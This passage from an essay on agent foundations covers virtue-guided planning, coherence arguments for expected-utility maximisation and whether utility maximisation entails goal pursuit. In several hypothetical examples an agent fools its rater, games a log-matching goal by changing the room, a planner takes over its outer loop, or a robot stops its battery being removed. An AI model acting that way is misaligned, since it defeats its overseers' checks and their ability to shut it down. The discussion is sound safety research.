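Being a good friend sometimes means organising a birthday party, and doing that well takes planning. Some people who expect virtue-guided AI therefore picture it as having an outer loop that is meant to embody a trait, such as loyalty, and an inner loop that chooses plans by their consequences.

Suppose the agent's friend Sam turns 40 next month.

1. The outer loop asks what a loyal friend would do and settles on a party.
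2. The inner loop compares dates, venues and guest lists, and looks for the plan that Sam is likely to enjoy most.
3. The outer loop checks whether a loyal friend would carry out that plan. If the plan is to fill the room by telling guests that a famous singer is coming, the outer loop rejects it and the inner loop tries again.

The agent isn't organising the party to maximise Sam's happiness or the amount of loyalty in the world, although it is highly competent and anyone who watched only the second step would call it a consequentialist. The trait could equally be one that nobody admires, such as stinginess. Supporters of this view admit that they have no precise mathematical way to distinguish such an agent from a consequentialist.

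### The missing procedure

Critics of the nested picture object that search over outcomes is the only known general method for turning intelligence into action. It works in any domain, given good forecasts and a way to rank outcomes. "Be loyal" is not a method of that kind. In their view, a virtue describes behaviour that some motive has produced and isn't itself a motive. Writing loyalty out as instructions would run into Yudkowsky's rulebook problem, which a chess program avoids because a short table of piece values influences nearly every move it makes.

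The usual reply comes from Aristotle, who included practical wisdom among the virtues. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a situation calls for, which includes foreseeing what each action will lead to. A truthful doctor predicts how a patient will take bad news, and uses that prediction to decide when and how to deliver it. She doesn't ask which statements would lead to the most truth or happiness. An agent can therefore predict consequences well without trying to maximise some outcome.

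The critics can accept all of that and still ask how practical wisdom works. Aristotle's account identifies it as an ability without giving the steps a programmer would need. Grietzer's scoring rule comes closest to supplying them, since it works in any domain where something can rate how honest or kind an action is. Nobody could write out such ratings case by case, but a language model can give them for situations that no programmer listed, and Grietzer proposes building a first version from one. Critics can then object that an agent searching for the highest-rated action may find one that fools the rater. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* makes this point about rewards written in ordinary language, arguing that an agent with a strong search will settle on whatever reading of a vague word suits it best.

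Outcomes can be hard to specify as well. Suppose a laboratory agent's job is to copy the temperature of a room into a log. The procedure is trivial to state. If the agent were instead given a goal, it might be to keep the gap between the log and the temperature as small as possible, but then the agent could leave the log alone and turn up the heating until the room matched it. So a simple kind of honesty can be easier to specify as a procedure than as a goal. However, copying a number takes almost no intelligence, and the critics want to know what the equivalent procedure would be for an agent that founds a science.

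### Keeping the planner subordinate

The nested picture also assumes that the inner loop will keep serving the outer one. If engineers knew how to make a powerful planner serve an outer loop based on loyalty, they could presumably use the same technique to make it serve people directly, and much of the problem of AI safety would be solved. The critics who raise this point think the danger depends on the task. Planning a party is a small job with a natural end, but if loyalty to Sam required making sure that no one ever harmed him, there would always be a more thorough plan.

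One answer is that the trait itself limits the search. A good friend doesn't spend a year perfecting the guest list, and would find it creepy to do so. But nobody has shown how an outer loop in a machine would detect when the planner should stop.

In Grietzer's version, the rating applies to computations as well as outward actions, so a kind agent also has to plan kindly, and a subroutine gets no credit for results it reached in some other way. This would remove the most obvious way for a planner to take over. But it's hard to say what would make one step in sorting a guest list kinder than another, and rating every step could take a lot of computation.

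The outer loop might also cause trouble on its own. An agent that wants to be loyal could be loyal today, or it could neglect its friends for ten years while it builds up the means to be much more loyal later. Grietzer's scoring rule favours loyalty today by capping the value of later actions, but training could produce either kind of agent.

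## Whether coherence arguments make capable agents maximise expected utility

An agent that follows rules or traits, like those in the previous section, might be capable and still wasteful. Yudkowsky and others have long used coherence arguments to predict that sufficiently capable agents will avoid such waste by maximising expected utility. These arguments combine a theorem about preferences with examples of agents that end up worse off after a series of trades. Hardly anyone disputes the theorem, but people disagree about how much the examples add to it.

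### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is certain is a lottery with one entry. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X. The mixture *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives the agent lottery X with probability *p* and lottery Z otherwise.

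| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Its comparisons form a consistent order |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z whenever 0 < *p* < 1 | Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one it prefers |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z for some *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 | Nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles the choice |

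The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y.

The traveller in the first section illustrates how utilities can be derived from preferences. We give her best outcome, arriving early, a utility of 1, and her worst, missing the flight, a utility of 0. She was indifferent between arriving just in time and a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving early and a 10% chance of missing the flight, so arriving just in time has a utility of 0.9. Independence lets us replace "just in time" with that gamble inside any larger lottery. Every lottery then reduces to some chance of arriving early and a remaining chance of missing the flight, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance of arriving early. The scale is arbitrary, so her original utilities of 10, 9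 and 0 describe the same preferences as 1, 0.9 and 0.

If the traveller's preferences break an axiom, the theorem implies only that no utility function fits them, not that the traveller will lose money. Anyone who wants to predict how an AI will behave also has to show that breaking the axioms would leave it worse off.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but has lost three cents, and after a hundred rounds it has lost three dollars. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because the utility of A would have to be greater than itself.

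In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky gives a version in which someone with circular preferences over pizza toppings pays a penny to end up with the same slice of mushroom pizza they started with. He calls this a dominated strategy because another available strategy, keeping the slice, does strictly better. Any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would prevent the loss, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one topping over another.

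An agent that sees all three offers coming can escape the first pump. It knows that if it ever held B, it would go on to buy A. Since it prefers C to A, it stops at C and has lost nothing by its own lights. But a seller can catch this agent too, by changing the offers:

1. The agent can buy A now for a cent, or wait.
2. If it waits, it can have B for nothing, or wait again.
3. If it waits again, it can have either C or A for nothing.

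At the last step the agent would take C over A. At the second step it would therefore take B, since waiting would get it C. So its choice at the first step is effectively between B and A less a cent, and it buys A. Because it looked ahead, it paid a cent for something it could have had free.

Yudkowsky extends the idea from rankings to rates of exchange. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. However much she likes oranges, she has lost three apples, because she gave four apples for each orange and got fewer back. Similarly, a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as his budget allows will behave roughly as if he had put a fixed price on a life, though he may find the idea of such a price repellent and never think of one. Like the theorem, the argument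 is about whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other, not about the thinking that produces them.

### Gambles and beliefs

Independence needs a different kind of pump. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

*u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m),

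while the second requires 0.45 × *u*($5m) > 0.5 × *u*($1m). Doubling both sides of the second gives 0.9 × *u*($5m) > *u*($1m), which contradicts the first. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox. The second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a 50% chance of getting to play, so independence requires the same choice in both.

Yudkowsky uses a switch and a coin to show how the paradox can lose someone money. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets a certain million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of five million with the switch at B. Before the toss she prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch there from A. When the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

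This argument is less convincing than the money pump for circular preferences. The player could pay the first penny and then stick to her plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. She would get the gamble she originally wanted without wasting any money, although after the toss she would have to turn down a guaranteed million that she had come to prefer. Or she could foresee that she would change her mind, and so pay neither penny.

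Similar arguments apply to beliefs. Suppose somebody thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Suppose someone offers her 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. She values this at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If her probabilities added up to only 0.9, she would refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1. Such "Dutch book" arguments give an agent good reason to keep its probabilities consistent, but they don't limit what it may want.

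### The egg and the wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems that AI safety researchers had cited. He found that none of them establishes that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless some utility function fits its preferences. Several of the theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, connect axioms to a utility function without mentioning losses, and the Dutch book arguments concern only beliefs.

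The closest candidate is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had called the real argument, as far as he understood it. The theorem concerns policies that specify what an agent does in response to each possible observation. Roughly, a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But Thornley points out that the theorem assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

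Thornley argues that having to choose between two options doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because an agent can lack a preference in two different ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot as soon as we add a dollar to it. But if she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may have no preference, and still have none when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. No utility function can describe her preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

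Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, showed that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences, instead of a single utility function. For example, one function might give the album 5, the egg 8 and the egg plus a dollar 8.1, while another gives them 8, 5 and 5.1. Both rank the egg plus a dollar above the plain egg, so the agent prefers it. The first ranks the album below both of these options and the second ranks it above both, so the agent has no preference between the album and either of them.

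The agent starts with the egg plus a dollar (A+). It has no preference between A+ and the album (B), so it may swap A+ for B. It also has no preference between B and the egg alone (A), so it may then swap B for A. It ends up losing a dollar for nothing, which can happen even if it knew about both trades in advance.

But the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it should never take an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, the agent may keep B but may not take A. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, following this rule doesn't make it worse off by its own preferences.

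He also argues that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what trades are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down W and must now choose between X and Y. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if the agent preferred X to Y but the rule forbade X because the agent preferred W to X. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer W to both X and Y, so if it had looked ahead, it would have kept W.

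Unlike gaps, circular preferences conflict with one another, so an agent that has them must sometimes act against one of them to protect itself with the rule. In the three-step offer above, that agent would reach the last step having turned down B. It likes C less than B, so the rule would make it take A, although it prefers C to A.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to rule out this escape. As Thornley describes it, Gustafsson argues that swapping B for A cannot be irrational in itself, because the agent doesn't prefer B to A and only the options still available should matter. But the two swaps together are irrational, because they leave the agent worse off than it had to be. If an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, the first swap must be the irrational one. A rational agent would therefore have to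 keep A+ whenever the alternative is a later choice between A and B. Gustafsson then uses this requirement to build a money pump in which the agent's preferences compel every choice that leads to the loss.

The crucial premise is that options the agent has given up no longer matter. This has some appeal because people often make bad decisions by dwelling on what they could have had. But Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on predicting what machines will do. Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices depend on its past, and an engineer could build a machine that follows it. Such a machine might be irrational by Gustafsson's standards without losing any money.

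Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

### Objections to Thornley

Thornley's title annoyed several commenters. One said that, by the same reasoning, he could claim there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Another quoted Yudkowsky's looser description of a coherence theorem as one showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency.

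Part of the disagreement is only about what to call a coherence theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the name for two kinds of result. Some show that inconsistent agents pursue dominated strategies, and others show that consistent beliefs or decisions fit some mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is clearly of the second kind. The argument about AI needs a theorem of the first kind, and Thornley's critics did not produce the one he said was missing.

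A better objection is that decision theory concerns only what an agent does. An agent that remembers what it turned down, and chooses accordingly, may appear to have complete preferences. Thornley replied that we cannot predict anything from behaviour until we say what the preferences are about. Someone who pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if she cares about flavours, but not if she cares about the sequence of trades. Once we specify what the preferences are about, we can detect gaps in an agent's preferences from its behaviour by offering it the egg and the album on different occasions, with and without the extra dollar.

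One critic thought completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system without it. Another commenter suggested that a system might lack completeness because comparing every pair of options takes too much computation, because it copies human values that have gaps, or because its developers trained it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. The commenter didn't demonstrate any of these, but the first two seem quite likely to occur in systems that people would pay for.

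### A contract about pizza

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to get rid of them. They picture the agent as a committee of two, called John and David, who must share a pizza and will swap it only for one they both prefer. Both like cheese least and sausage most. Their utilities for the toppings in between are as follows.

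| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to swap their mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap their anchovy for pepperoni, so they miss a two-step route from mushroom to pepperoni.

They could sign a contract in advance. John promises to accept offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David promises to accept offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they draw lots over whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that the two swaps happen equally often. Suppose that over a hundred dinners the contract leads them to swap ten mushroom pizzas for anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas for pepperoni. They eat anchovy as often as before and get ten pepperoni pizzas in place of ten mushroom ones, so each of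 them gains ten points.

The contract also gives the committee a complete ranking, with anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps in a ranking are unstable, because an agent with them can do better by its own standards by committing to fill them in. They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs proper proofs. One weakness they list is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract.

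Thornley's reply in the comments focuses on this last point. If the committee knows that pepperoni will be on offer later, it can accept the anchovy and then swap it for the pepperoni. It can do this without a contract if it follows a rule against choosing any sequence of trades when another available sequence is at least as good for both members and better for one. If the committee doesn't know about the later offer, it won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change.

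Wentworth answered that real agents plan ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley thinks the rule can handle this uncertainty. If there is an even chance that pepperoni will be available later, taking the anchovy is a lottery, and the committee can compare that lottery with keeping the mushroom. This works in principle, but working out such lotteries for many possible trades could take a lot of computation.

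A far-sighted designer might still fill in the gaps of a short-sighted agent. Even then, Thornley shows, the gain depends on which offers are common. Suppose that half the time an agent that picks A misses a chance to get A+, and half the time one that picks B misses a chance to get B+. If the agent picks A with probability *p*, it misses out with probability

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is, so giving it a fixed preference doesn't help. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time, always picking B cuts the chance of missing out to 40%. To do better than that, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead.

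Another commenter noted that the contract works only if people can repeat and reverse the trades. John and David would both rather live than die, but neither is likely to sign a contract that randomly trades one of their lives for the other's.

Thornley concedes that although an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to fill them in, it has no reason to object to filling them in either. That is awkward for people who hope to use such gaps to design AI systems that accept being shut down.

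### How many gaps would last

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a rule for choosing among whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and leaves out any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, whether or not it faces uncertainty. The result requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

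Petersen then asks whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, since every choice rules out some later ones. He argues that this does not happen if the agent knows which decisions it may face. If it comes across decisions it had never imagined, some gaps can close. But suppose its options fall into groups, such as eggs and albums, and it can compare options within a group but not between groups. There will then always be at least as many options among which it still picks arbitrarily as there are groups. (This proof leaves out chance events.)

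Wentworth objected that this answers the wrong question. Once the agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences, so the rule merely fills in all the gaps in its preferences at the start. Petersen answered that following a plan isn't the same as having a preference. An agent that picks B from a set containing A, A+ and B might pick A+ if offered the same set again, which an agent that strictly preferred B would not do. Petersen is right about what the agent prefers, but Wentworth's point still matters to anyone affected by the one plan the agent picked.

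Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) avoids some of these complications by using a very simple world, in which each action has a completely predictable result and the agent cares only about the state of the world at one final moment. This makes inconsistency easy to spot. Suppose an agent can reach either the beach or the mountains from each of two junctions, and it heads for the beach from one and the mountains from the other. No strict ranking of the two destinations fits both choices.

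The argument depends heavily on the assumption that only the final moment matters, which excludes agents like Nadia, who care about what they do on the way. A commenter complained that people treat the harmless claim that some utility function describes an agent as if it established the alarming claim that the agent works like a utility maximiser inside.

### Which losses would shape an AI

The ban on circular preferences has the best support. Such preferences cost an agent money even when it looks ahead, and it can avoid the loss only by acting against one of them. The Dutch book arguments for obeying the laws of probability are also strong, at least for an agent that acts on its probabilities when it bets. Independence has weaker support because an agent that violates it can avoid losing money by sticking to a plan. The economist Jerry Green, whose work AI researchers have relied on here,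 assumed every other axiom and, as Thornley notes, still claimed only a "qualified bolstering" of independence. Completeness has the weakest support. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), though he thinks the way it fails is instructive.

A capable agent could therefore have no cycles in its preferences, reason well about probabilities and still have no single utility function. Yudkowsky also argues that a machine cleverer than we are will look coherent to us, because we won't be able to see whatever mistakes it still makes. This is reasonable for cycles, but less relevant to gaps in preferences, because an agent that handles gaps well isn't making a mistake.

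An AI with exploitable preferences may never lose much, because someone has to offer it the right trades in the right order. An agent with circular preferences among pizzas may never meet such a person. An AI that negotiates prices all day with other programs is more exposed, since its opponents can try thousands of sequences of offers and repeat whatever works. Its owner would probably notice the losses and retrain it.

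*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) defends the view that coherence arguments reveal a pressure on AI systems towards goal-directed behaviour, against Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. Such a pressure can exist without being strong enough to make every agent coherent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts) observes that the arguments apply only to creatures whose choices could frustrate their own preferences. They don't apply to a pure text predictor that prefers no outcome to any other, because no trade could leave it with an outcome it likes less.

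Pressure towards coherence, where it exists, may come mainly from training. As a commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out, a short-sighted agent with circular preferences gets what it wants at every step and may never see anything to correct. But a training process that penalises the agent's losses can still change it. This would remove the cycles that led to losses in training, but might leave those that never came up.

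The simplest way to avoid cycles could produce complete preferences as a side effect. An agent that compares 1,000 products two at a time has to make 499,500 comparisons, and any of more than 166 million groups of three could contain a cycle. If it gives each product a single score instead, it needs only 1,000 scores and cannot have a cycle. It also cannot have a gap, meaning a pair it is unable to rank, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Engineers might choose this method to save computation, even if nobody tried to exploit the system. But they could also score each product separately for price and safety, and have the agent prefer one product to another only when it does better on both. That would rule out cycles just as reliably, but it would leave a gap wherever one product did better on price and the other on safety.

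## Whether maximising a utility function means pursuing outcomes

An agent that maximises expected utility need not be trying to bring anything about, because the theorem doesn't restrict what can count as an outcome. The traveller cared about when she reached the airport, but another agent could care about the exact sequence of movements it makes on the way, and the theorem would apply to it equally well.

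### The twitching robot

In 2018 Shah used this freedom to show that any behaviour maximises some utility function. In his essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he imagines a robot that does nothing but twitch. A utility function can assign 1 to every history (the whole sequence of situations and actions) in which the robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. The robot always gets 1, the highest possible value, so it maximises this function perfectly. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the option whose name begins with "A", and even for a rock. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same observation about utility functions over histories.

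Shah's twitching robot is not trying to twitch as much as possible. A robot with that aim would have reason to acquire spare parts and a secure power supply, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent one could be a threat. If his robot breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to histories in which it breaks down at that moment.

If the function awards points step by step, the robot can sometimes score more by departing from the pattern. Suppose it has 100 steps, earns one point per correct twitch, and will disable its battery with the third twitch. It would do better to skip that twitch, giving up one point to earn 97 more. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that awarding nothing after the first departure fixes this.

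Shah was answering an argument he used to hear often: a superintelligent system would be rational, so it would satisfy the axioms, so it would maximise expected utility, so it would seek power and kill everyone. The last step doesn't follow if harmless behaviour also maximises some utility function. He adds that in a universe an AI could predict perfectly, the axioms about gambles would have nothing to apply to, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent order of preference. AI would presumably be no safer there, but it is hard to see how a consistent order of preference could make it dangerous.

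He makes a similar point about the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. If a function gives 1 to all acceptable histories and, by mistake, to one in which somebody stubs a toe, it is slightly wrong, but the worst result is a stubbed toe. The warning makes sense for mistakes about broad goals, a much narrower class of error.

### Two states of a lamp

How much behaviour a utility function rules out depends on what it assigns utility to. Suppose a lamp is either on or off, and at each step an agent can "stay", which leaves the lamp as it is, or "switch". The agent's utility depends only on the state of the lamp after each step, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Over ten steps starting from off, an agent that switches at the first step and then stays gets 10. An agent that always switches gets 5, because the lamp is on half the time.

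Changing the numbers doesn't help. If one state is worth more than the other, an agent that has reached the better state can collect the higher value at every remaining step by staying. Switching costs it the difference at once, and it can never make up the loss, because no step is worth more than the higher value. An agent that always switches leaves the better state within two steps, so over two or more steps it is never optimal. The exception is an agent that values both states equally, for which every policy is optimal. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

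If utility can also depend on the action, we can subtract a point for staying and nothing for switching, which makes "always switch" the only optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general method, which is to assign 0 to the approved actions in each state and −1 to the rest. Any fixed rule from states to actions can be made optimal this way, so the lamp example rules out constant switching only because utility there depends on states alone.

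Even utilities over states and actions can't express every instruction. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with two states, two actions and four policies, three of them acceptable. This could be a cleaner who alternates between two rooms and may skip either one but not both. If the reward depends only on the current room and action, the three acceptable policies can be equally good only if skipping each room is as good as cleaning it, and then skipping both is just as good. The designer can make skipping both worse by letting the acceptable policies differ in value, or by letting the reward depend on what the cleaner did in the previous room.

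| Utility depends on | Values to specify for 100 steps with the lamp | Can "always switch" be the only best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | 2 | No |
| The state and the action | 4 | Yes |
| The whole history | About 10³⁰ | Yes, and so can any other fixed policy |

The last row shows the downside of the extra freedom. Abel and colleagues leave out utilities over histories partly because there are far too many histories to learn about.

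A commenter on Shah's essay suggested considering only utilities over states that contain no record of the agent's actions. Shah asked in reply why anyone should assume that an AI's preferences take that form. People's preferences often don't. A marathon runner, for example, doesn't get what she wants by taking a taxi to the finish line, even though she ends up in the same place.

The boundary between states and histories also depends on how we describe the world. If the lamp had a counter that recorded every switch, an agent that cared only about a high reading would turn the lamp on and off forever, even though its utility depended only on the current state. Many things in the real world record past events, including people's memories.

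An agent that cares only about the final state can also behave in many different ways. In Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, only the final state matters. An agent that wants the lamp on after five steps, starting from off, can flip the switch at every step and get what it wants. Its policy is still not optimal, because it would have switched the lamp off at the last step if the lamp had already been on, but an observer would not have seen that.

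Assigning utilities to histories also makes inconsistency almost impossible to detect. In Thornley's example, someone pays to swap flavours in a circle, but her choices can still be consistent because she cares about the sequence of trades. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that if outcomes are histories, two different actions can never lead to the same outcome, because each history includes the action taken.

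*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that expected utility theory implies little about an advanced AI's goals unless we add constraints on its utility function. Economists routinely add one by assuming that people prefer more money to less. Without such a constraint, a person could love having £1.01 and hate having £1.02, and almost any purchase she made would be consistent with the theory.

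### Restating morality as maximisation

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about "consequentialising", which means restating a moral theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. The method is to rank outcomes as worse if they include whatever the theory objects to. For example, Nadia, who won't tell one lie to prevent her colleagues from telling five, could rank any history in which she lies below any in which only they lie.

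Her colleagues would need different rankings, each with that person's own lies at the bottom. Nadia also refuses to tell one lie now to avoid telling five tonight, so her ranking has to change over time. The philosophers James Dreier and Douglas Portmore accept rankings that vary in this way. Dreier thinks the important division in ethics is between theories that give everyone the same aims and theories that give each person their own. Portmore is drawn to such rankings because they let us keep both ordinary moral verdicts and the appealing idea that it is never wrong to do what is best.

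Campbell Brown replied in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that if every theory were a form of consequentialism, the word would have no content. He argues that a real consequentialist theory uses one ranking for everybody, which excludes Nadia's, and that it always leaves a person at least one right option. No ranking can match a theory on which someone who has made two incompatible promises does wrong whichever she breaks, because one of her options always ranks highest or several tie for first.

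Brown's remaining condition is roughly that a single ranking must fit the theory's verdicts across different choices. An example from the philosopher Joe Horton shows how a theory could fail it. A passer-by can save one or both of two children from a collapsing building, but she will lose both arms either way. Many people think she may save both or neither, but may not save just one, since saving the other would require no further sacrifice. If only one child were there, she may save that child or not. Saving one child therefore ranks below saving none in the first case, but equal to it in the second. A consequentialiser could remove the conflict by treating "saving one child" and "saving one child when she could have saved two" as different outcomes. But this makes the rejected options part of the outcome, and with enough detail of this kind the restatement becomes as empty as the robot's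 utility function.

A successful restatement doesn't describe how anyone decides, either. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest path between two points, but it doesn't compare paths. Nadia rules out the lie before she compares any options, and a philosopher has to learn what her rule forbids before writing down her ranking. Dreier has made the related point that "maximise expected utility" is odd advice, because a person who breaks the axioms of decision theory has no utility function to maximise, and one who obeys them is already maximising it.

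### Predicting a chess program

The robot's utility function is useless for predicting its behaviour, because nobody can specify the function without already knowing how the robot will twitch. Ronny Fernandez, in a reply to Shah, based a definition on this point. He accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but suggests that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising one. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but asking which move would help it win is far quicker.

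Fernandez also offers a version that depends less on the observer, which compares the shortest computer programs that predict a system's behaviour. For the robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world and works out which twitch the utility function favours. For a good chess player, a program that refers to winning may be shorter than one that doesn't. The choice of programming language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount.

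Shah objected that some of his relatives treat their laptops as though they were pursuing goals, which is no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. His objection works against a definition based on whichever model a particular person finds easiest. It has less force against the shortest-program version, since an accurate short description of a laptop probably wouldn't mention goals. Another commenter argued that to find out whether the goal-based model fits a proposed AI, we would have to work out how the AI behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives people.

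Others appeal to the simplicity of the utility function. A table that listed an arbitrary action for every history would be larger than the universe, so no one will build an AI from one. Shah replies that some aimless systems are very easy to build, such as a twitching robot made by wiring a random number generator to a motor.

His answer shows that a simple policy differs from a simple utility function. "Twitch once a second" is a simple policy, and "the total number of twitches" is a simple utility function. A robot with either would usually do the same thing. But if someone came to remove the battery, the robot with the policy would keep twitching until it stopped, while a clever robot with the utility function might try to prevent the removal. Assuming a simple utility function therefore makes goal-directed behaviour more likely, but it also assumes that the system is looking for ways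 to raise its score. Shah accepts this for a machine that explicitly stores a utility function and maximises it. He would expect such a machine to be goal-directed most of the time, because a utility function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down.

### From weak goals to stronger ones

Grace accepts that every behaviour is consistent with maximising something, but thinks people conclude too much from this. A pressure towards coherence can matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if it doesn't rule out any behaviour. And whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, which may differ from an invented utility function. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second couple to drive off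 once they agree.

She also describes a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly that series of purchases. But if it wanted a good membership and a low price, it has wasted money by its own standards, and it or its developers have a reason to correct its behaviour.

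Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent with much the same aims, pursued more efficiently. If an agent can't decide whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated. An agent that stops undoing its own work also gets more done, like a company that no longer cycles through three chief executives with different plans. So these corrections should usually make a partly goal-directed system more goal-directed, and should rarely turn it into a robot that only twitches.

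She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. According to AI Impacts, an agent would reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, could change its own preferences, stood to lose enough to make the change worthwhile, and treated the loss as a reason to change. An agent with circular preferences might instead decide that losing money is good, since it lost the money through trades it liked.

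Some odd preferences escape this pressure because they are consistent. For example, an agent might value a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. Its owner, who wouldn't pay $13 for one on any day, may still want to change those preferences.

In the comments on Grace's essay, she and Shah found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. She distinguished an agent with weak goals, which has some drive towards something at least sometimes, from one with strong goals, which pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence gives an agent with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He thought on balance that a superintelligent AI would care about things, but he didn't find this obvious, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, cared about anything.

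Shah has also replaced "imply" with the more precise "entail" in his title, as a commenter on Grace's essay had suggested. Many readers had taken the original wording, that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behaviour, to mean that they don't even make it more likely. Separately, Shah came to think that deep reinforcement learning was more likely to produce AGI than he had believed when he wrote the essay, and therefore that goal-directed systems were more likely too.

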